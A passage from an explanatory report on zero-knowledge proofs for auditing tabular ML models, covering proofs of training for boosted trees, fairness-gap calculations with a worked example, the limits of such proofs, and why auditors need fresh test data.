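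Proofs for tree-based models also exist. Luck and colleagues describe one that covers a secret decision tree's predictions and its accuracy on a dataset. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that an XGBoost model is the result of running the training algorithm on committed data. For 100 trees, the proof took 19 to 53 minutes on a fast network, depending on the dataset. The owner and the verifier had to stay connected throughout and exchange 52 to 154 gigabytes.

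EBMs also consist of boosted trees, so a similar proof of training should be possible. It might be slow, since ZKBoost's running time grows in proportion to the number of trees and an EBM uses thousands of trees, though they are much smaller. A proof of training would also fail if someone had edited the model's curves by hand, even for good reasons. The developer could also commit to the original curves, prove that they came from the data, and prove that the final table differs from them only in the places listed in the edit log.

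### What a proof leaves open

The auditor may have asked for the wrong property. A proof that nationality contributes nothing does not rule out proxies such as postcode. A better statement would compare the average scores of two groups, because this includes the effect of every proxy. Suppose applicants are spread over the four income bands like this:

| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
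| Foreign applicants | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Citizens | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Difference | +20% | 0 | −10% | −10% |
| Contribution of income | −30 | −5 | +10 | +25 |

Multiplying each difference by the contribution below it and adding the results gives −6 + 0 − 1 − 2.5 = −9.5, so the income curve puts foreign applicants 0.095 points behind citizens on average. Adding the same sums for all other features gives the exact gap in average score. The insurer could prove this total without revealing any single value. The auditor would need to know how each group is spread over the bands, and over the cells of any pairwise maps.

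Zhang and colleagues' fairness score includes the same kind of sum, but they use it to calculate an upper limit on the gap in the rate of favourable predictions, such as approvals. The limit is far too loose to serve as a guarantee for any one model, however sound the cryptography. For one model that predicts who earns a high income, the real gap between men and women was 0.19 and the proved limit was 10.3, although no such gap can exceed 1. Within each dataset, models with smaller gaps got lower scores, so the score may help to compare similar models.

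The explanation method may also be unsound. ExpProof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly, but LIME's linear rule may still describe the model poorly. Yadav and colleagues add that an owner could train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations. Explanations read directly from a GAM's committed table largely avoid both problems.

A proof also does not show that the inputs are true. If a credit agency wrongly reports that an applicant's record is eight months long, the bank can still prove that it calculated the score correctly from that figure. The agency could sign its data digitally, which would show where the error came from but would not correct it. Training data can also be false, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit does not protect against a model owner who manipulates the data.

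A zero-knowledge proof does not itself reveal the model, but if customers can see exact scores, a competitor can still reconstruct a simple GAM from a few hundred queries.

### Why the test data must be fresh

If a model's owner knew the data used to certify it beforehand, the certificate may not hold once the model is in use. Luck and colleagues propose that the owner first commit to the model. The auditor then draws test cases independently of the model and its training data, and the owner proves how the committed model performs on them.

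They also calculate how many cases the auditor needs. Suppose the insurer promises an error rate of at most 5%. The auditor allows a margin of δ = 0.02 for chance and passes the model if its error rate on n test cases is 7% or less. The probability of failing a model that keeps the promise, or of passing one whose true error rate is above 9%, is then at most:

2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases, this is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. To halve the margin with the same certainty, the auditor needs four times as many cases.

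The owner sees the test cases during the audit, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model, and these can be hard to get. For loans or life insurance, it can take years to find out which predictions were right. The guarantee also covers only people from the population that the auditor sampled. A cryptographic proof of Amsterdam's test results, for example, would not have revealed the bias that appeared in its pilot. The statements about the insurer's table need no test data, so they would remain true even if the applicants came from a different population.
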